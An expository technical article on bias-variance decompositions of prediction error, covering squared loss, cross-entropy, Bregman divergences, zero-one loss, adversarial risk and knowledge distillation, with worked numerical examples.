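# Bias-variance decompositions for adversarial risk and for knowledge distillation

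## What do bias, variance and noise mean in prediction error?

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that splits a predictor's expected error into noise, which is randomness in the label; bias, which is the error of the average prediction; and variance, which is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Statisticians were writing about the trade-off between bias and variance by the 1950s. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave the version that later work on neural networks starts from. Researchers have since extended it to adversarial risk, where an adversary perturbs each input to maximize the predictor's error, and to knowledge distillation, where one model learns from the probabilities that another model assigns.

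### One input, many training sets

A model depends on the finite sample used to train it. If we draw many training sets of the same size from the same source and train one model on each by the same procedure, the models' outputs for the same new input will differ. The average of those outputs is the mean prediction at that input. Bias measures how far the mean prediction is from the target, and variance measures how widely the individual predictions spread around the mean prediction.

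Geman and colleagues ran this experiment on an artificial problem where they knew the right answer everywhere. Points in a rectangle belonged to one of two classes, coded +0.9 and −0.9, separated by a sine curve with some random mixing near it. They drew 100 training sets of 100 points each and trained a small network on each set. With five hidden units, the mean output followed the true pattern closely, and the bias was about 0.05. But individual networks drew quite different boundaries, and the variance was about 0.13, so most of the avoidable error came from the chance differences between training sets.

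### Deriving the split for squared loss

A model trained on training set D makes the prediction f at a new input x, and f̄ is the mean prediction at x over all training sets. The label of the new input is y, and ȳ is the average label at x. The label can vary for the same input. For example, one annotator may read a smudged digit as a 4 and another as a 9.

Start with a single training set and split the error at the average label: y − f = (y − ȳ) + (ȳ − f). Squaring and averaging over possible labels gives

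E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − ȳ)²] + (ȳ − f)² + 2(ȳ − f) · E[y − ȳ].

With D fixed, f is a number, so it can come outside the average in the last term. That leaves the average deviation of a label from the average label, which is zero, so this cross term vanishes.

That step assumes that the deviation y − ȳ still averages to zero once D is known. It does, because the test label is a fresh draw, independent of the training set and therefore of the prediction. Without that independence, the cancellation fails. If the test example had also been in the training set and the model had memorised its label, so that f = y, the error would be zero however noisy the label was. In the formula, averaged over labels, the first two terms would each equal the noise and the cross term would equal minus twice the noise. The split therefore describes error on new examples and is not a reliable guide to training error.

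Next, average over training sets. Only (ȳ − f)² depends on D, and the mean prediction splits it: f − ȳ = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − ȳ). The new cross term is 2(f̄ − ȳ) · E_D[f − f̄], where E_D denotes the average over training sets. Its first factor is the same for every training set. Its second factor is zero, because f̄ is by definition the average of f. No assumption about the model or the data enters at this point. The full result is

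E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − ȳ)²] + (f̄ − ȳ)² + E_D[(f − f̄)²].

The terms on the right are the intrinsic noise, the bias and the variance, in that order. Some papers write the middle term as "bias²", while others call the squared quantity itself "bias". For a classifier, which outputs a vector of class probabilities, squared Euclidean distances replace the squares, and the same argument applies to each coordinate. Averaging the pointwise identity over test inputs gives a decomposition of the whole test error. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, needs a different kind of average prediction.

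### Two equally likely fits

A simple example is the model f(x) = θx with input x = 1. The label is always y = 1, so there is no noise. Half of all training sets lead to θ = 0.6 and the other half to θ = 1.2.

The squared errors of the two fits are 0.16 and 0.04, so the risk, meaning the expected loss, is 0.10. The mean prediction is 0.9, which misses the label by 0.1, so the bias is the square of that, 0.01. Each fit lies 0.3 from the mean prediction, so the variance is 0.09. Bias and variance add up to the risk of 0.10. Variance makes up nine tenths of it, and averaging the two fits would remove that part, leaving an error of 0.01.

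Now suppose the label is noisy, taking the value 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, so that its average is still 1. The fit with θ = 0.6 then has an expected squared error of 0.20, the fit with θ = 1.2 has 0.08, and the risk is 0.14. The bias and variance of the prediction are unchanged. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the label, which no choice of θ can remove.

### Why noise usually ends up inside the bias

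Computing the bias requires the mean label ȳ, and estimating ȳ directly requires several labels for the same input. Most datasets have only one label per input. If the mean prediction is 0.9 and the only label is 1.2, we can't tell from that label alone whether the difference comes from bias in the model or noise in the label.

The usual workaround is to measure the squared distance from the mean prediction to the observed label. Its average, E[(y − f̄)²], equals noise plus bias. In the noisy example it is 0.05, of which only 0.01 is bias in the strict sense. Geman and colleagues did this when they moved from artificial data to handwritten digits, arguing that a reader could still identify most of the digits after they had flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes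 noiseless labels. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, define bias using the observed label. Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep a separate noise term for regression but drop it for classification, for simplicity.

Counting noise as part of the bias doesn't affect the variance, which is calculated without test labels. It also doesn't affect comparisons of bias between models on the same test data, because the noise adds the same constant to each model's bias. But it weakens a claim that bias is the larger part of the error, since some of the measured bias may be noise that no model could remove.

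Noise in the training labels changes the trained model, so it contributes to the variance and sometimes to the bias. It is not part of the intrinsic noise, which concerns only the label at test time.

In some problems the intrinsic noise is zero. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) train networks to predict molecular energies computed by a fixed quantum-chemistry method, so the same molecule in the same configuration always has the same label. The networks also output a variance, which is conventionally interpreted as label noise. Because the labels had no noise, this variance reflected whatever the model had failed to explain in its training data. During fine-tuning it fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the actual squared error on unfamiliar test molecules. A network's own noise estimate is therefore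 a poor estimate of the intrinsic noise in the decomposition.

### Randomness from the data and from initialisation

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. The thought experiment with many training sets leaves this out. Neal and colleagues bring it in with the law of total variance, which divides the variance in two:

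total variance = (average variance over seeds within one training set) + (variance over training sets of the seed-averaged prediction).

A seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run. Suppose each of the two fits above is an average over two seeds. Training set A gives predictions of 0.5 and 0.7, and training set B gives 1.1 and 1.3. The variance within each training set is 0.01. The variance between the seed averages, 0.6 and 1.2, is 0.09, so the total variance is 0.10.

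A researcher who had only training set A and retrained with new seeds would measure a variance of 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. The average prediction on A is 0.6, so the apparent bias would be 0.16, while the true bias is 0.01. On B the apparent bias would be 0.04. The two apparent biases average 0.10, which is the true bias plus the 0.09 of variance that cannot be measured by changing only the seed. Tolloso and colleagues build each ensemble from ten networks trained on the same data with different initialisations, and accordingly treat disagreement among the ten as only a proxy for uncertainty about the model.

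The two-way division can also give different answers depending on which source of randomness is handled first, as Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Suppose seed 1 gives 0.6 on training set A and 1.2 on B, while seed 2 gives 1.2 on A and 0.6 on B. All of the variance, 0.09, appears to come from the seeds if we fix the training set, but from the data if we fix the seed. Averaging over either source gives a constant 0.9, so neither has an effect on its own and the whole 0.09 belongs to their interaction. Adlam and Pennington give the interaction its own term and prove that theirs is the only division that treats the sources symmetrically and stays consistent when some of them are averaged out. In a model simple enough to analyse exactly, they found that the interaction makes the variance blow up at the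 size where the model can just fit its training set. Averaging over either source removes the blow-up, just as it removes the variance in the example.

Retraining on a new sample normally also means starting from new initial weights, so the variance measured this way usually includes the effects of both and their interaction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes its use of "variance" from the classical one and studies, without retraining, how far a model deviates from its own average behaviour. Its main metric, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that is variance. The same calculation would give 0.9 for the two-fit example, but error-incoherence is computed from variation in one model's behaviour rather than variation across training sets.

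### The U-shaped curve and its failure

Researchers classically used the decomposition to choose a model's size. A small model has high bias because it cannot represent the target well. A large model can, but it also fits random details of its training sample, so its variance is high. Test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as size increases, with its lowest point at an intermediate size. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". In their own digit experiments, however, variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and perhaps to having stopped training early.

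Large modern networks do not follow the rule. Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer and found that both fell as the layer grew wider, even with only 100 training examples. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. They varied the width of ResNet34, an image classifier, from an eighth of the standard size to four times it. At each width they trained six copies, each on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found the same pattern with other architectures, other image datasets and cross-entropy loss, and they note that the peak is also visible in Neal and colleagues' plots.

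Test error is the sum of the bias and variance curves, so its shape depends on their relative size. In the main experiment, bias was much larger than variance, so the error fell as the network widened. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance peak grew large enough to show in the test error, which fell, rose and fell again. This pattern, called double descent, had puzzled researchers who looked only at test error.

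### Adversarial perturbations, adversarial training and distillation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's loss as large as possible. For a trained model f and a loss ℓ, the adversary solves

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation radius ε limits the size of the change to an input, measured in a stated norm. For images, the norm is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, and a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted class. Adversarial risk is the expected loss when every test input receives its worst perturbation within this radius. The worst perturbation depends on the model. In the two-fit example, lowering x increases the loss for the fit with θ = 0.6, while raising x increases the loss for the fit with θ = 1.2.

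Adversarial training fits the model to perturbed inputs instead of the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it as a minimisation wrapped around the adversary's maximisation. On n training examples the objective is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Neither problem can be solved exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate a solution to the inner one with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves back inside the permitted radius if the step has left it. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed examples as though they were ordinary data. When they started the attack from many random points, the final losses were very similar. This is evidence that the approximation is good, but it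 does not rule out a rare and much worse perturbation that the attack missed.

Distillation trains a student model to match the class probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model or an ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these probabilities, the soft label, carry information that a bare class name lacks. A picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far likelier than taking it for a carrot. To bring out such small probabilities, they divide the scores behind them by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution when T is above 1. The student minimises a weighted average of two cross-entropies:

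(1 − λ) · T² · H(p_T, q_T) + λ · H(y, q).

Here H(p, q) = −Σ p log q is the cross-entropy, p_T and q_T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, q is the student's output at temperature 1, and y is the true label. The soft label's gradients shrink as 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small λ. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also matched a large teacher, which made 67. They also say that soft labels reduce the variance of the gradient between training examples. That is variance within a single training run, so the spread of the student's predictions across training sets has to be measured separately.

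## How does the decomposition work for cross-entropy?

If a model trained on D gives the true class a probability of p, its cross-entropy loss is −log p, using natural logarithms. The loss is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Splitting the expected loss around the arithmetic mean of the predictions, as for squared loss, leaves a variance term that depends on the label.

### Why the arithmetic mean fails

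Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two equally likely training sets. One training set leads to a model that gives class A a probability of 0.9, and the other leads to a model that gives it 0.5. If the true class is A, the losses are 0.105 and 0.693, so the expected loss is 0.399. The arithmetic mean of the predictions is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.357. If we call that the bias, the remaining 0.043 looks like a variance. (Rounded figures here and below may differ from their totals by 0.001.)

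If the true class is B instead, the same models have an expected loss of 1.498. The loss of the mean prediction is 1.204, which leaves a remainder of 0.294. This supposed variance is almost seven times as large as before, although the models disagree exactly as much. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, gave a decomposition for logarithmic scoring. Heskes (1998), in *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*, wrote out its two-class form, which uses the arithmetic mean, and noted that its main disadvantage is that the variance depends on the target.

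We could instead measure the scatter in a way that ignores the label. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(a‖b) = Σ a_c log(a_c / b_c),

is the extra expected cross-entropy from predicting probabilities b when the classes actually occur with probabilities a. It is zero only when a and b are the same. The average KL divergence from the arithmetic mean to the two models is 0.118. But adding this to 0.357 gives 0.475, well above the expected loss of 0.399.

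### Averaging the logarithms

Heskes's solution was to average log-probabilities. For each class c, the geometric mean prediction is

p̄_c = exp(E_D[log p_D,c]) / Z, where Z = Σ_c exp(E_D[log p_D,c]).

Here p_D,c is the probability that the model trained on D gives to class c. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

E_D[−log p_D,c] = −log p̄_c − log Z.

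When the true class is c, the expected loss equals the loss of the geometric mean prediction plus −log Z, which is the same for every class. If the arithmetic mean is used instead, the remainder varies with the class.

Let q be the Bayes class probabilities, meaning the true probabilities of the classes at this input. The test label is independent of the training set, so we can average the identity over classes with weights q. The expected loss is then −Σ q_c log p̄_c − log Z. Adding and subtracting Σ q_c log q_c turns this into

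expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p̄) − log Z, where H(q) = −Σ q_c log q_c.

H(q) is the entropy of the label, which is the intrinsic noise for this loss. KL(q‖p̄) is the bias. To show that −log Z is a variance, average the same identity with weights p̄ instead of q:

E_D[−Σ p̄_c log p_D,c] = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c − log Z.

Moving the entropy of p̄ to the left leaves E_D[KL(p̄‖p_D)] = −log Z. So −log Z is the average divergence from the geometric mean prediction to the individual models, and the full decomposition is

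expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p̄) + E_D[KL(p̄‖p_D)].

The same algebra works for any distribution a, and gives E_D[KL(a‖p_D)] = KL(a‖p̄) − log Z. The average divergence from a to the models is therefore smallest when a = p̄. Heskes started by defining the variance as this minimum, and derived the geometric mean from that definition.

### Why Z is at most 1

A variance should never be negative, which requires Z ≤ 1. Jensen's inequality proves this directly. It states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The exponential function is convex, so for each class

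exp(E_D[log p_D,c]) ≤ E_D[exp(log p_D,c)] = E_D[p_D,c].

Summing over classes gives Z on the left and 1 on the right, because each model's probabilities sum to 1. Z equals 1 only if every training set leads to the same prediction.

Yu and colleagues give a proof for logistic regression, a two-class model, but write an inequality the wrong way round. The function they use, log(Σ exp z_c), is also convex, so Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≤ 0. They write log Z ≥ 0 and conclude that Z ≥ 1, which would make their variance, −log Z, zero or negative. Their proposition that the variance is non-negative is still correct, and reversing the inequality repairs the proof.

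### The two models again

For the models that give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for class A and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for class B. They add up to Z = 0.894, and dividing each by Z gives 0.75 and 0.25. With two classes, a shortcut is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The models' odds on class A are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the mean odds are 3 to 1.

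The variance is −log 0.894 = 0.112. The noise and bias depend on how often class A is the true class:

| True probability of class A | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.399 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.619 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 1.498 |

When the true probability is 0.8, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.25) = 0.007. It is small because the geometric mean prediction, 0.75, is close to the true probability. Most of the loss is noise, and nearly all of the rest is variance. Computing the expected loss directly gives the same total, 0.8 × 0.399 + 0.2 × 1.498 = 0.619.

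With one observed label y per input, the average of −log p̄_y estimates the sum of noise and bias, which is 0.507 in the middle row. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) uses this version, with 20 training sets for each data size, and calls all of −log p̄_y the bias, including the noise. Yu and colleagues also apply the decomposition to perturbed inputs. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) applies it to student models.

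### Ensembles and overconfident models

Under squared loss, averaging all the models' predictions removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Under cross-entropy, this is true only if we average the log-probabilities. An ensemble that averages the two models' probabilities gives class A a probability of 0.7. If A is the true class, the ensemble's loss is 0.357, only 0.043 below the expected loss of a single model. Averaging the probabilities removes the variance of 0.112 but raises the bias from 0.288 to 0.357. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work on ensembles, that averaging predictions does not in general preserve the bias.

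The arithmetic mean can still be the better prediction. If the true class is B, its loss is 1.204, compared with 1.386 for the geometric mean.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to confident models. If the first model gave class A a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the arithmetic mean would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, but the geometric mean would rise from 0.75 to 0.99. The variance would triple, from 0.112 to 0.337. A large cross-entropy variance can therefore come from differences in confidence between models that all favour the same class. In the extreme case, if one model gives a class zero probability, the geometric mean does too, whatever the other models predict. Heskes acknowledges this as a disadvantage, though only where the models estimate their probabilities carelessly.

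### Bregman divergences

Squared loss and cross-entropy have clean decompositions for the same reason. Squared distance and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, a family of losses of the form

D_F(a, b) = F(a) − F(b) − ∇F(b) · (a − b),

where F is a strictly convex function and ∇F is its gradient. Geometrically, D_F(a, b) is the height of F at a above the plane that touches F at b. The function F(a) = ‖a‖² gives squared distance, and F(a) = Σ a_c log a_c gives the KL divergence between probability distributions. For a label y that names one class, the KL divergence from the label to the prediction is exactly the cross-entropy.

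Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves the general result in a note that first appeared on his website in 2013. For a label y with average ȳ and a prediction f,

E[D_F(y, f)] = E[D_F(y, ȳ)] + D_F(ȳ, f̄) + E_D[D_F(f̄, f)].

These terms are again noise, bias and variance. The central prediction f̄ satisfies ∇F(f̄) = E_D[∇F(f)], so we find it by averaging the gradients and converting the result back into a prediction. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) calls this an ordinary average in a "dual space". For squared loss, the gradient is 2f, so f̄ is the arithmetic mean. For KL divergence, each coordinate of the gradient is log f_c + 1, so we average the logarithms.

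The decomposition works because the label y and the prediction f appear together in only one term of D_F(y, f), the product ∇F(f) · y. Every other term depends on just one of them. Since y and f are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages of ∇F(f) and y.

Pfau's derivation does not require the central prediction to sum to 1. Applied to the two models, it gives the raw geometric means 0.671 and 0.224. When the true class is A, extending the KL divergence to vectors with any positive sum splits the loss of 0.399 into a bias of 0.294 and a variance of 0.106, but the central prediction is not a probability distribution. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that the decomposition still holds when the probabilities must sum to 1. The central prediction is then the normalised geometric mean, with a bias of 0.288 and a variance of 0.112. The worked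 example in that paper gives the variance as log Z, but it should be −log Z.

Heskes also proves a converse for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. If the expected value of such a loss splits into noise that doesn't depend on the predictions, variance that doesn't depend on the labels, and a bias between the two central values, then the loss must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables. Zero-one loss, which is 0 for the right class and 1 for any other, and absolute error are not in this family, so no choice of average prediction can give them this decomposition. Heskes adds that Bregman divergences are inherently sensitive to outliers, so the decomposition doesn't extend to losses designed to resist them.

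### Domingos's general form and zero-one loss

Researchers still want to decompose the error rate, which is the average zero-one loss. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, keeps one set of definitions for every loss L and gives up the requirement that the terms simply add. The "main prediction" y_m is the value with the smallest average loss relative to the models' predictions. It is the mean for squared loss, the median for absolute error and the most frequent class for zero-one loss. If y* is the best possible prediction at an input, t is the label and y is a model's prediction, then the noise is N = E[L(t, y*)], the bias is B = L(y*, y_m) and the variance is V = E_D[L(y_m, y)]. The general form is

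expected loss = c₁N + B + c₂V.

Both multipliers are 1 for squared loss. For zero-one loss with two classes, c₁ = 2P(y = y*) − 1, where P is the probability over training sets, and c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is y* and −1 otherwise.

The negative multiplier means that variance can reduce the error. Suppose there are two classes, the label has no noise, and 60% of training sets lead to a model that predicts the wrong class. The main prediction is wrong, so the bias is 1. The variance is 0.4, because 40% of the models disagree with the main prediction. With only two classes, those models must be right, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If all the models predicted the wrong class, the variance would be 0 and the error would be 1.

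Noise can also lower the error when most models are wrong, because a wrong prediction sometimes matches a noisy label. If 40% of models predict the best class and the label differs from that class 10% of the time, c₁ is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the error falls from 0.60 to 0.58.

With more than two classes, variance helps less, because a model that disagrees with a wrong main prediction may choose another wrong class. When the main prediction is wrong, c₂ becomes −P(y = y* | y ≠ y_m). If 60% of models choose one wrong class, 30% choose another and only 10% are right, the variance is still 0.4, but c₂ is −0.25 and the error is 0.9.

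Domingos measured these effects on 30 datasets, training models on 100 resampled training sets for each and assuming noise-free labels. In decision trees, the variance on inputs where the main prediction was wrong typically offset a large fraction of the harmful variance on other inputs. Domingos argues that this helps explain why decision trees can classify well even though they change a lot between training sets.

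Because c₂ changes from input to input, average bias and average variance do not determine the average error. For example, in a two-class problem with two noise-free inputs, the main prediction might be right on the first and wrong on the second. If both inputs have a variance of 0.4, their errors are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.50. If the variances are 0.45 and 0.35, the average bias and variance are unchanged, but the average error is 0.55. For this reason, *The Hot Mess of AI* reports bias and variance for zero-one loss but does not calculate the variance's share of the error.

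Heskes's 1998 paper derives an additive alternative by treating zero-one loss as a limiting case of cross-entropy. The variance is the share of models that disagree with the majority, and the bias is the majority's share minus the true class's share. In the example with 60% of models wrong, the variance is 0.4 and the bias is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which sum to the error of 0.6. But this bias depends on how the models' votes divide as well as on the main prediction.

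Domingos's definitions also need a change to reproduce the cross-entropy decomposition. They put the models' predictions in the first argument of the loss when choosing the main prediction, and in the second when measuring the variance. The order makes no difference for a symmetric loss such as squared or zero-one loss. For KL divergence, Domingos's order makes the main prediction the arithmetic mean, which gives the earlier values of 0.357 and 0.118 that do not add up to 0.399. Putting the predictions in the second argument both times gives the geometric mean, and both multipliers are then 1.

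## How is adversarial risk split into bias and variance?

The decomposition for clean inputs averages many models' predictions at the same input. Under attack, the models no longer share an input, because a perturbation that raises one model's loss may lower another's. Yu and colleagues therefore attack each trained model separately and compute bias and variance from the resulting predictions.

### Each model at its own worst input

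For a test input x with label y and a model f_D trained on training set D, the adversary chooses the model-specific perturbation δ_D, within radius ε, that maximizes the squared error ‖y − f_D(x + δ)‖².

Let g_D = f_D(x + δ_D) be the model's prediction at its own perturbed input, and let ḡ = E_D[g_D] be the average of these predictions over training sets. The definitions are then

adversarial bias = E‖y − ḡ‖², and adversarial variance = E‖g_D − ḡ‖²,

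where the averages run over test examples and, for the variance, over training sets too. Yu and colleagues state that the two terms add up to the adversarial risk and leave the check to the reader.

The check is short. By the choice of δ_D, the largest loss that the adversary can cause is ‖y − g_D‖². Once we write it this way the maximum has gone, and g_D is just a random vector that depends on D. For a fixed labelled example, the last step of the clean derivation then applies with g_D in place of f_D, and the cross term vanishes because g_D averages to ḡ:

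E_D‖y − g_D‖² = ‖y − ḡ‖² + E_D‖g_D − ḡ‖².

Averaging over test examples gives the result, so the split is exact for any model and any radius.

The identity is also exact when δ_D is not the worst perturbation, as long as a rule assigns one perturbation to each combination of model and labelled input. This matters for deep networks because projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation. The two terms then add up to the average loss that the attack achieved, which is at most the true adversarial risk. Yu and colleagues use such an attack to estimate both terms from models trained on separate parts of a dataset.

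### The two fits under attack

In the earlier example, the model is f(x) = θx, the input is 1, the label is 1, and training gives θ = 0.6 or θ = 1.2 with equal probability. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, the adversary can move the input between 0.9 and 1.1. When θ = 0.6, the model predicts too low, so the adversary lowers the input to 0.9 and gets a prediction of 0.54. When θ = 1.2, the model predicts too high, so the adversary raises the input to 1.1 and gets 1.32.

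The squared errors are 0.2116 and 0.1024, and the adversarial risk is their average, 0.157. The mean of the two predictions is 0.93, which gives an adversarial bias of 0.07² = 0.0049. Each prediction lies 0.39 from that mean, so the adversarial variance is 0.1521.

The risk has risen by more than half, yet the bias has halved. The two fits err on opposite sides of the label, and the adversary pushes them further apart, moving the first down by 0.06 and the second up by 0.12. Their mean therefore rises by 0.03, towards the label. At a radius of 1/3, the predictions would be 0.4 and 1.6. The adversarial bias would then be zero and the risk of 0.36 would be all variance, so a low adversarial bias is not evidence of robustness.

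The pattern reverses if both fits err on the same side. Suppose that training leads to θ = 0.6 or θ = 0.8, which has the same clean risk of 0.10:

| Fits | Radius | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.1521 | 0.1570 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1369 | 0.0081 | 0.1450 |

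The adversary now lowers both predictions, and it lowers the better one more because that fit has the larger θ, so the predictions move closer together. This raises bias and lowers variance. Of the three quantities, only the risk has to rise with the radius, since a larger radius gives the adversary more choices.

Under squared loss, clean bias is the error that remains after we average all the models into an ensemble. Adversarial bias also loses this useful interpretation. For example, averaging the fits 0.6 and 1.2 gives the model 0.9x. An adversary would lower its input to 0.9, giving a prediction of 0.81 and a squared error of 0.0361. This is about seven times the adversarial bias of 0.0049, which comes from averaging predictions made at two different inputs.

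With several input features, the ensemble's adversarial error can instead be lower than the adversarial bias. Suppose one model outputs the first feature and the other outputs the second, both features are 0.5, and the label is 1. An adversary with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 can lower either model's prediction to 0.4, so the adversarial bias is 0.36 and the adversarial variance is zero. The strongest attack on the average of the two models spreads the perturbation over both features and lowers the prediction only to 0.43, for an error of 0.33.

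### When two perturbations are equally bad

The worst perturbation is not always unique. Suppose the label in the two-fit example is 1.2. The fit with θ = 1.2 is then exactly right, and the adversary does equal damage by lowering its prediction to 1.08 or raising it to 1.32. The other fit again goes down to 0.54. The risk is 0.225 in both cases, but the split is not the same:

- If the adversary lowers the prediction to 1.08, the bias is 0.1521 and the variance is 0.0729.
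- If the adversary raises it to 1.32, the bias is 0.0729 and the variance is 0.1521.

Adversarial bias and variance can swap values depending on how the attack breaks ties between equally damaging perturbations, without changing the adversarial risk. Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties could have a similar effect if an approximate attack finds one perturbation for some models and another for the rest.

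### One perturbation for all the models

A model-specific perturbation requires access to the trained model. An attacker who knows the training procedure but cannot inspect the trained model could only choose a shared perturbation, the one that does the most damage on average over training sets.

If the attacker adds the same δ to the input of both fits, 0.6 and 1.2, the average squared error is 0.10 + 0.9δ². The terms proportional to δ cancel because, to first order, a shift that raises one fit's error lowers the other's by the same amount. The worst shared perturbation therefore moves the input to either end of its range, 0.9 or 1.1. The risk is then 0.109, compared with 0.157 for model-specific perturbations.

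This is a case of a general inequality for any loss ℓ:

E_D[max ℓ(f_D(x + δ), y)] ≥ max E_D[ℓ(f_D(x + δ), y)],

where both maxima run over the permitted δ. To prove it, fix any shared δ. Each model's worst loss is at least its loss at that δ, so the average worst loss is at least the average loss at δ. This holds for every δ, including the one that maximises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when a single perturbation is worst for all the models, as it is for the fits 0.6 and 0.8. Adversarial risk is the left-hand side. Researchers who craft one set of perturbed inputs and reuse it on every model will usually measure something smaller.

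### What happens to the noise

In the clean derivation, noise separated from the rest of the error because the test label was independent of the prediction. When the adversary sees the label, the label determines the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbed prediction depends on it. Adversarial risk still splits into adversarial bias and adversarial variance, because this split holds for each labelled example separately and has no noise term. But we can no longer remove the noise from the adversarial bias by subtracting a constant.

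Linear models show how large the effect is. For these, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use an exact formula for the worst-case loss:

max (y − (x + δ) · θ)² = (|y − x · θ| + ε‖θ‖_*)².

Here ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value that |δ · θ| can take when δ has norm 1 or less. A perturbation within radius ε can therefore shift the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_* in either direction, and the adversary shifts it away from the label. The dual norm depends on how we measure perturbations. For weights of 3 and −4, it is 5 if the radius limits the Euclidean length of δ, and 7 if the radius limits the largest change to any one feature. A radius of 0.1 then allows a shift of up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

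Suppose a model is correct on average. It predicts 1 at x = 1 with θ = 1, and the label is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The clean risk is 0.25, all of it noise. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can move the prediction by 0.1, so it raises the prediction to 1.1 when the label is 0.5 and lowers it to 0.9 when the label is 1.5. The error is 0.6 each time, and the adversarial risk is 0.36. If noise separated as before, the risk would be 0.25 + 0.1² = 0.26. The additional 0.10 is the cross term, 2 × 0.5 × 0.1. There is only one model, so the adversarial variance is zero and the whole 0.36 counts as adversarial bias.

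Even the extra 0.01 in the first calculation arises only because the definition of adversarial risk keeps the original label while the input moves. If the average label at input x is x, then a prediction of 1.1 is correct at an input of 1.1, but the definition counts it as an error. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) identifies this assumption in the usual definition for classifiers. The assumption is reasonable for an image whose content a tiny perturbation doesn't change, but less reasonable for a regression target that varies smoothly with the input.

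### An adversary that does not see the label

Noise separates again if the adversary knows only the average label. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, define adversarial risk this way and argue that it fits the common situation in which nobody yet knows the future label. The adversary picks a prediction g without seeing y, so the expected squared error over labels is the noise plus (ȳ − g)², where ȳ is the average label. Since the choice of g can't affect the noise, the adversary simply maximises the distance from ȳ. Applying the variance identity to the resulting predictions gives all three terms:

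expected loss = E[(y − ȳ)²] + (ȳ − ḡ)² + E_D[(g_D − ḡ)²].

For linear models we can compute exactly how much the adversary gains by seeing the label. Let r = y − x · θ be the residual, and average over the labels at one input. Subtracting the two risks leaves

gain = 2ε‖θ‖_* · (E|r| − |E[r]|).

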